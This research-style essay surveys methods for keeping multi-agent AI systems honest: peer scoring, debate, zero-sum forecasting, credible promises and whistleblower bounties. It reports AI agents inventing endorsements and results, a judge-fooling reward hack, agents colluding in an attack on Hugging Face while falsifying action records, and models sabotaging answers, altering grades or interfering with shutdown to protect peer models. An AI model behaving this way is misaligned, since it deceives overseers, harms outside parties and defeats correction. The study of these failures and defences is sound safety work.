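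The honest agents' behavior may also matter. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) simulated populations in which some agents always told the truth but never questioned others, and some checked and challenged claims. Adding more agents that only told the truth could bring diminishing returns or even backfire, because deceivers could exploit them. Agents that checked claims made deception less rewarding. The simulation follows simple rules and contains no language models, so its result is a hypothesis for experiments to test. If it is right, a company should choose agents trained both to be honest and to check what others report.

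## Experiments with peer scoring and debate

The deceivers in those experiments lost nothing by lying, because nobody scored their reports. Peer scoring and debate give agents a reason to be accurate without an answer key. Peer scoring compares each agent's answer with the others', while debate rewards one agent for exposing another's errors. Researchers have tried both on language models, often with an overseer weaker than the models it oversees.

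### Peer scoring with a very small expert

Qiu and colleagues adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, in which an expert predicts the target's report before and after hearing from the source. Their version scores long written answers in four steps:

1. A program shows the expert, a small language model, three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave.
2. It adds a new question and the source's answer, then measures how probable the expert finds the target's actual answer.
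3. It measures this probability again without showing the expert any of the source's answers.
4. The source's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

The expert only has to assign the target's answer a higher probability after reading the source's answer. It doesn't need to be able to answer the question correctly or tell a good answer from a bad one.

In the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions, and Qiu and colleagues prompted one to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about 60 times smaller. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 covering 85 subjects. The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring in each pair. This recovered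 most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they also chose pairs by having a judge model mark each answer from 1 to 10. Training on those pairs worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The scores changed the model's weights, so this was training without an answer key. The conditions were favourable, since three of the four participants weren't trying to deceive. The experiment also measured accuracy, which doesn't establish honesty. A model could earn high scores by learning what its peers usually say, even when it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues identified the same problem with training on an engineer's verdicts.

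### When a weaker expert works better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones without any training. They used experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and participants with 2 to 27 billion. Peer scores separated the two better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

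Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer has little effect on its prediction. A weak expert relies on the source, so a false answer makes its prediction worse by more and gets a much lower score.

However, a stronger expert can make peer scoring unreliable. In another test, the participants had from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

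| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer scoring | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but that can't explain why some correlations are negative. A company with a reasonably capable judge would have done better here by asking the judge directly.

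An expert's size alone doesn't predict how well it will do. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen expert gave the honest copy the higher score 80% of the time, compared with 44% for a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing candidate experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average peer score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

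Most of the deceptive models in these tests had been prompted to deceive. To test a more realistic case, Qiu and colleagues used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Small experts again detected its deception better than large ones.

### Agents with different beliefs

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem covers agents that share the same beliefs, and their second covers agents whose beliefs differ. With n participants and m experts, the second theorem limits what an agent can gain by lying to ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

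$$m, n \;\ge\; \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one agent's answer can indicate another's, and L₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. The theorem relies on averaging, because a lie might succeed by exploiting one expert's unusual beliefs but is unlikely to succeed against the average of many experts.

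The theorem requires an unrealistic number of agents for written answers. Earlier, the formula gave nearly 700 participants for a question with two possible answers. It gives about 870,000 if answers can be any text of up to 1,023 characters and everything else stays the same. These figures may be too low, because the theorem has a term that grows with 1/ε, while the proof refers to one that grows with 1/ε², as is usual when estimating an average from a sample. Using ε² in the formula raises the requirement for the two-answer question to almost 9,000. The experiments worked with a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

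### More than one deceiver

Both theorems cover only the case where one agent lies and the rest are honest. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues vary the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Deceivers | Who scores higher with a 7-billion-parameter expert | Who scores higher with a 360-million-parameter expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest agents | Honest agents |
| 2 of 4 | Deceivers | Honest agents |
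| 3 of 4 | Deceivers | No consistent winner |

Peer scoring with the larger expert rewarded deception once half the group was lying. With the smaller expert, switching from honesty to deception lowered an agent's score on average, whatever the others did. In the simple peer-prediction example, an agent scored higher by being honest only when more than 62.5% of its peers were honest. An expert can lower that threshold because it sees the target's earlier answers and may learn what the target tends to say.

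Qiu and colleagues call this a test of collusion, but they instructed each deceiver separately to answer falsely and did not require the deceivers to agree on a lie. Agents that coordinated could make their answers predict one another much better, so these results probably underestimate the danger. The original group of five has three strategic agents. That share falls between the last two rows of the table, so the group's scores could favour either side even without coordination.

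### One honest agent against one liar

Debate gives each answer one advocate, however many agents gave that answer. The company could choose one agent that answered "passed" and one that answered "failed", and have them argue before a judge who can't read the whole log. Only one of the three strategic agents would then take part. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and the agent that convinces the judge wins the reward.

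Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this form of oversight in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that the judge doesn't have to understand a complicated case if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one point. Suppose the agent that answered "failed" says a temperature exceeded its limit. Its opponent replies that engineers had raised the limit, and the first agent says the new limit applies to a different product. The judge now needs to check only one line of one document.

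In theory this works even for very long arguments. If a false argument has a million steps, the honest debater says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

A debater's gain is its opponent's loss, so two debaters that care only about winning can't both gain by agreeing on a lie. But if both also want the product shipped, the one arguing for "failed" might lose on purpose.

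### Arguments with a hidden flaw

The honest debater can lose if it can't find the error in its opponent's argument. Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up in practical tests of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a large product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If it picks the wrong range, its opponent splits that range again and eventually wins.

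A strategic agent could do the same in the safety test by arguing for "passed" with thousands of claims about the log that are too difficult to check individually. One way to prevent this is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. But long arguments would then require a lot of work, which debate was meant to avoid.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution lets the opponent express uncertainty. In their protocol, called prover-estimator debate, a debater named Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims, and her opponent, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong.

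Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Hiding the flaw no longer helps Alice, because Bob doesn't have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average gain and needs only bounded extra computation.

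The protocol also has to let an honest Alice win when Bob gives low probabilities to true claims, which is possible only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the argument that most studies support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer, but it still shouldn't reward false ones.

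If an argument has d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. Bob must keep his own errors well below this amount, and the bound on his computing power grows with the inverse square of the error he allows. If he allows a tenth of Alice's reward, the bound includes a factor of about 6.6 million. This bound is for the worst case, so a practical version might need much less computing power. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

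### Whether debate helps real judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024, debate between models helped when the models could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were less consistent when the judge had the same information.

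*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems without training the debaters. Debate improved on advice from a single model only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In two pairings of models where debate had no effect, the judges checked the work much less often once a critic was involved. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

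Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries improved people's judgments but had inconsistent effects on AI judges. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The study recorded what judges believed beforehand, so that answers they already knew wouldn't count as gains from debate.

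A debater assigned to the true side may not believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out this problem, and its main finding implies that an honest agent has an advantage over one that is lying. But an agent that sincerely believes a false answer has the same advantage, so debate may favour honest agents over liars without favouring true answers over honest mistakes.

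### Training through debate

Kenton and colleagues trained a model by debate instead of only testing how debate affects a judge. The model solved a maths problem as Alice, then criticised the solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes that went to her, and Bob's was 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

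Without a critic, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that pretended to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions used tricks like this. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stable accuracy matters more than the small gain at the peak, because without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

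The experiment also shows that rewards can easily override an honesty prompt. In some runs, a prompt told Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirmed correct solutions and criticised only real flaws. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. By the end he behaved the same as in runs where the prompt told him to attack every solution. An agent prompted to be honest may therefore not stay honest for long if it keeps learning from rewards.

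Even when a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, training with rewards raised her accuracy to almost its usual peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent that had learned to deceive through training would be a harder test.

The debaters still made some dishonest statements. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob routinely invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge, and her accuracy nearly matched what it was with the stronger judge and no reply. But she used capital letters and accusations in her replies. A company using this method might get a more accurate final answer even if the debaters make many false statements.

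The benefits also depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob won almost every time by writing at length. Bob learned slowly even when the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues found in a similar experiment that critics learned to exploit the judge. All these results come from maths, where a judge can check individual steps. Whether an agent acted in good faith may be much harder to settle this way.

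### Predictions that change the decision

An agent can also mislead a principal by influencing which of its predictions gets tested. Suppose a company is choosing between two designs, and a forecaster knows that design A has a 50% chance of success and design B 25%. The company will build whichever looks better and pay the forecaster by the logarithmic rule for its prediction about that design. If the forecaster is honest, the company builds A, and the forecaster's average score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance but reports B honestly, the company builds B and never tests the false claim about A. The forecaster's average score is then −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

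*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example with these numbers, originally from Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that if the company always builds the design with the better forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster.

Hudson's solution is to score each forecaster relative to the others. With n forecasters, the score of forecaster i after the company takes action a is

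$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_{j,a})$$

where s is an ordinary strictly proper score for the prediction p. The scores always add up to zero. Choosing a more predictable design no longer helps anyone, because it raises every forecaster's ordinary score.

Suppose the company has two forecasters and believes the more favourable prediction for each design. If one says A has a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%, the company builds A and the liar scores −0.22. If both say 20%, the company builds B and both score zero. Either could then gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie isn't an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company chooses the best action and every forecaster is honest about that action. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

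Unlike peer scoring, the method requires the company to observe what happens after it acts. It also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. A forecaster that wants the company to build B only needs to claim that B has a 51% chance of success, which lowers its score by 0.14 points on average against an honest rival. The company could average the two predictions instead, which Hudson proves also works for two forecasters that care only about their scores. But averaging lets a biased forecaster change the decision while losing even fewer points. It can say that A has no chance and B has 26%, so that B's average is slightly higher than A's. It loses little because its claim about B is almost correct and the company never tests its claim about A. With strategic agents like those in the safety test, the company would need large scores or another way to limit their influence.

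Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary scoring, a model learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and its forecasts became less accurate overall. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked better when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model than when they were identical. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the same facts, though the simulation suggests that some disagreement doesn't ruin the method.

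### Promises an agent can believe

During training, a reward changes an agent's weights whether or not the agent expects it. After training, a company can only promise a reward, and the promise works only if the agent believes it. Suppose an agent would lose something worth 2 points by admitting that it misreported a test, and the company offers 10 points for the admission. If the agent thinks the offer is genuine with probability b, and cares only about points, it will confess when

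$$10b > 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b > 0.2$$

An agent has good reason to doubt such offers. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, control most of what they see, and face no law against defrauding them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three policies to make some promises believable:

- The company would never make false offers in situations where it might one day want to make a real deal, such as paying an agent to reveal its goals, do its best on a test or monitor other agents.
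- The company would choose a secret or public phrase and always tell the truth when it appears. Filters would stop outside users from including the phrase in their messages.
- The company would compensate an agent that suffers harm by helping it, especially if someone had deceived the agent. It would save the model's weights so that it could pay later.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an unnamed AI company. Only designated staff could use the special phrase, here a pair of markers around a statement. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. False statements could appear between the markers only in the text from which a model first learns language and in tests of a model that the company has taught not to trust the markers. The draft makes no firm commitment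 to compensation because its authors haven't settled how that would work.

The policies are meant to allow safety tests, many of which depend on deceiving the model. Redwood Research says that one well-known study of hidden behaviour in models would have broken the first rule. In that study, the researchers offered a model a deal and didn't keep their side when it confessed. In a later experiment, researchers offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training. They kept their main promises, but the original prompt still contained false information about how Anthropic trained Claude.

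The main doubt is whether an agent could ever know that a policy is real. It would learn about the policy from training data, prompts or web searches, and the company could fake any of these. Cryptographic signatures don't solve the problem, because a language model would probably need outside software to check one, and the company could tamper with that software. Redwood Research hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to fake convincingly, so companies should adopt policies early and keep to them. An agent that believes the policy exists must still judge whether the company will follow it when honesty would hurt the company's interests.

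## Deployed agents, and whether agents report one another

In most experiments so far, the researchers chose the task and knew the right answer. When agents do open-ended work, somebody has to reconstruct what happened and compare it with what the agents said. Few observers can do this, because it requires access to the agents' actions and reasoning as well as their messages.

### What the AI Village agents told people

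The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several developers share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, such as reducing global poverty. Each agent has its own computer and internet access. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky compares what the agents told people with what they had done. The agents in that comparison were built on 2025 models.

Tekofsky doesn't describe a sampling method or count each kind of falsehood, and the examples are probably the most striking ones. The largest set of examples comes from two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, but the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

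Many of the false claims grew from one agent's mistake. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents offered it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the polite refusal to mean that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. In later emails, agents claimed that a senior director had tested the tool and that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally, although Opus's own memory file recorded the refusal next to Sonnet's claim.

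Trust in a colleague can't explain all the false claims. When the agents promoted a puzzle game, they had no colleague's mistake to build on. Most were accurate at first but began to invent things after five to ten emails. The table lists the main kinds of falsehood, each with an explanation that doesn't involve lying.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
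| Invented endorsement | Heifer had adopted the benefits tool | Agents repeated and inflated a colleague's mistake |
| Invented popularity | Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers and testimonials for the game | None is obvious |
| Overstated success | Sonnet 3.7 said it had sent emails and set up web pages for its shop, and a fan found that it hadn't | It confused a plan with finished work |
| False result | o3 announced that it had won a vote on its leadership, when 9 of 13 votes were against it | It stated a guess as a fact |
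| False excuse | Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed software faults for its own misplaced clicks | It misjudged the cause |

These examples aren't enough to rank the models by truthfulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were all truthful, but it sent only seven, while the Claude agents had many more chances to stray from the facts.

Tekofsky found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie in its written reasoning. When Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers, it reasoned only that such figures would show the game's relevance. o3 often filled gaps with invented details, such as a username, and seemed to forget it had invented them once the system had compressed its memory. An agent that does this is dishonest when it first presents the detail as real, but not when it repeats the detail a week later, because by then it believes it. Neutral questions like those in the MASK benchmark could have helped establish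 what the agents believed at the time.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills in which each agent was meant to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by permitted methods. They found a way to leave messages for one another and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the test would score their work.

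The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

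The agents mostly tried to help one another. Besides files, they posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and 6,700 results. Agents that had set off false alarms apologised and corrected them. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then hesitated. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it decided to. In Shi and colleagues' games, models broke more than half of the promises assigned to them, but those models were competing. Here, nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and most had the same goal.

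After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for digital signatures to guard against false messages, and together signed 429 messages. Lamport and colleagues' procedure depends on reliable agents checking such signatures, but at least one of these agents acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents were less honest with the people who ran the test. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating, though no such scorer existed. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries. All the false entries METR found were small trials.

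METR found that agents rarely thought about deceiving people. In the clearest cases, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they sent to Hugging Face. But a company relies on a scorer's results, so an agent that falsifies a record to mislead the scorer also gives the company a false report. GPT-5 lied more often to an AI overseer than to a human one, and these agents may have been even more willing to deceive a program that only marks answers.

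Some agents objected. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued the attack but avoided anything that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner for access using credentials found on a hacked system, and the other agent obeyed. But of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, often after noting that it was outside their task, and one gave the justification "task impossible, peers doing it."

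No agent alerted a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, which meant telling the agents responsible.

An agent can therefore refuse to take part in wrongdoing without telling its principal about it. Honesty training may not change this. The model that Li and colleagues trained to confess didn't disclose its hidden objective until asked, and in the July test no supervisor asked. A company could periodically ask its agents what the others are doing, and give them a place to report it. In CaML's experiment, two models that had often falsely claimed success almost stopped once they had the option to report that another agent hadn't done its work.

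### Lies that nobody noticed

Observers can count only the lies they find. In the AI Village, a fan's email exposed one false report. METR's automated search for falsified records missed several that the investigators came across in other ways, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

Two independent searches can sometimes give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 lies and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's lies, so probably found about half of all lies, which suggests a total of

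$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

The two reviewers together found 50 lies, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes that every lie is equally easy to find. Both reviewers would tend to miss a skilful liar's reports, so the estimate would be too low.

METR's investigation also relied on agents reporting on agents. The transcripts were so long that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One copy described a deceptive contribution to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second copy to check this description, it suggested that the first had made the incident sound too serious. METR saw no sign that the copies lied, but couldn't rule it out.

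OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts came mainly from a search for those that had used the message board. They therefore can't show how often agents misbehave in general.

Causes are even harder to establish than numbers. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. Nobody varied one factor at a time in the AI Village either. Researchers would have to give the same goals to agents that differ only in honesty training to find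 out whether that training matters there.

### Models that protect other models

An agent might protect another agent by not reporting it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. To protect another model, all eight acted against their users' goals, for example by putting deliberate errors in their answers or interfering with a shutdown.

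According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models assigned to grade another model sometimes pretended to mark accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought no one was. The prompt contained nothing about protecting the other model. A company that asks one agent to review another could therefore get a false report even if neither agent gains anything from it.

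In a later Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, may dislike harming other agents in general, or may feel something like solidarity with other AIs. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the eight models, confirmed that models protect their peers, and do so more after working well with them. But it found no significant difference between protecting a model from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired, which counts against solidarity among AIs as the main cause.

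If the models mainly act to avoid causing harm, whether they report a failure should depend on the consequences. An agent that would hide a failure when reporting it would lead to a shutdown might readily report it if the only result were a repeat test. A company could also choose reviewers that have never worked with the agent under review. The replication suggests that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

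### Whether agents report wrongdoing unasked

In *WhistleBench*, Agrawal and colleagues test how likely a language model is to report wrongdoing without being told to. An attempt counts if, without the user's approval, the agent messages someone such as a regulator, a journalist or an internal authority, or saves incriminating correspondence where it shouldn't. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) call *WhistleBench* perhaps the only work that deals directly with enabling AI to blow the whistle.

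A principal that wants to know about its own agents only needs them to report one another's conduct to it, through a channel it has provided. A model might do this reliably even if it would never write to a journalist, and a model that often writes to regulators might work badly with other agents and report on them unreliably. WhistleBench scores are therefore only indirect evidence about the five agents in the safety test.

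The agents must also notice the misconduct. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which AI Village agents took turns secretly sabotaging a shared project. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the others, each on its second try, after learning from earlier attempts. A DeepSeek agent became "entirely paranoid", in Tekofsky's words. Practice may therefore make saboteurs harder to catch, and suspicion alone doesn't make an agent good at detecting them.

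### Immunity and bounties

Competition authorities rely on insiders to expose cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. The first member to confess escapes punishment. In 2016, the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros, but MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose similar leniency for AI agents. The first agent to reveal a collusive plan, with records to support it, would keep its rewards, and later confessions would earn less.

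Suppose each of the three strategic agents in the safety test gets 1 point for a false "passed" and loses 5 if the company finds out. The company has a 10% chance of finding out by itself, and another agent reports the lie with probability r. An agent that keeps quiet can then expect

$$1 - 5\,(0.1 + 0.9r) = 0.5 - 4.5r$$

An agent that confesses first gives up its point but is not fined, so it gets 0. Confessing is better if r is above 1/9, or about 11%. A single honest agent that is likely to speak up can therefore make the strategic agents confess, even though it would lose a majority vote. But if all the agents behaved like those in the July incident, r would be close to zero, and immunity alone would not make confessing the better choice.

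The company could then add a bounty, and any bounty above 0.5 makes confession better than silence even if no other agent would report. Idowu and colleagues also suggest dedicated whistleblower agents. Some would work alongside the other agents and earn bounties for accusations that an overseer confirms, while others would only watch for hidden coordination. These rewards give members of a coalition a reason to betray it, whereas Jurca and Faltings' payments aim to make lying unprofitable for the coalition in the first place.

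There is still little evidence that such schemes work among AI agents. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which penalties almost eliminated collusion between simple pricing programs, but the simulation tested punishment rather than confession. Fines and bounties work only on agents that care about them, and immunity works only if a deployed agent believes the company will keep its promise.

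### False accusations and other objections

A bounty can encourage agents to invent or stage misconduct. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. In the example, suppose all three strategic agents lie and one then reports the other two. Together they get the bounty B, two bonuses and two fines, or

$$B + 2 - 10 = B - 8$$

A bounty between 0.5 and 8 therefore gets them to report without making the trick profitable. This protection disappears if the accused agents can escape their fines, for instance if their maker replaces them with slightly altered versions. Idowu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new agent.

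Honest accusers will also make mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 reports are false, and a watching agent flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It makes nearly 60 accusations, of which only nine are right. Punishing agents based on these accusations alone would be unfair and would teach the others little. But if the company uses the accusations only to decide which reports to check, it finds nine of the ten false ones by checking about 6% of all reports. The company should pay a bounty only after such a check, and should penalize agents that knowingly make false accusations. Otherwise the three strategic agents could accuse the two honest ones.

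An accusation about a test result takes less effort to check than one about another agent's intentions. Idowu and colleagues worry that false alarms could overwhelm whoever has to verify them. Some collusion may also go unreported because no agent is aware of it, as when agents built on the same model all settle on the same lie without communicating. An outside observer could notice the similar answers, but agents with similar training also agree for innocent reasons.

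Colluding agents may punish an informer by excluding it from later cooperation. Slavkovik and colleagues propose replacing the reporter's name with a pseudonym and letting only designated investigators look up the real one. Reports would normally go first to an internal compliance office, but urgent reports, and those the office fails to act on, would go to an independent auditor or a regulator. Their rules cover reports about the organisation that makes or deploys an agent, but a company could use the same protections for reports about other agents. In the July incident, a complaint on the message board had no such protection because every agent there could read it.

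For people outside the company, the most serious objection is that agents trained to report could end up monitoring users. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart home that calls the police because a teenager is smoking marijuana. They favour very strong privacy at home and treat disclosures about users as rare exceptions to confidentiality, separate from whistleblowing. A company can follow the same principle by rewarding agents only for reports about other agents' conduct. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because an agent's records often contain its users' conversations, which anyone investigating the agent may have to read.
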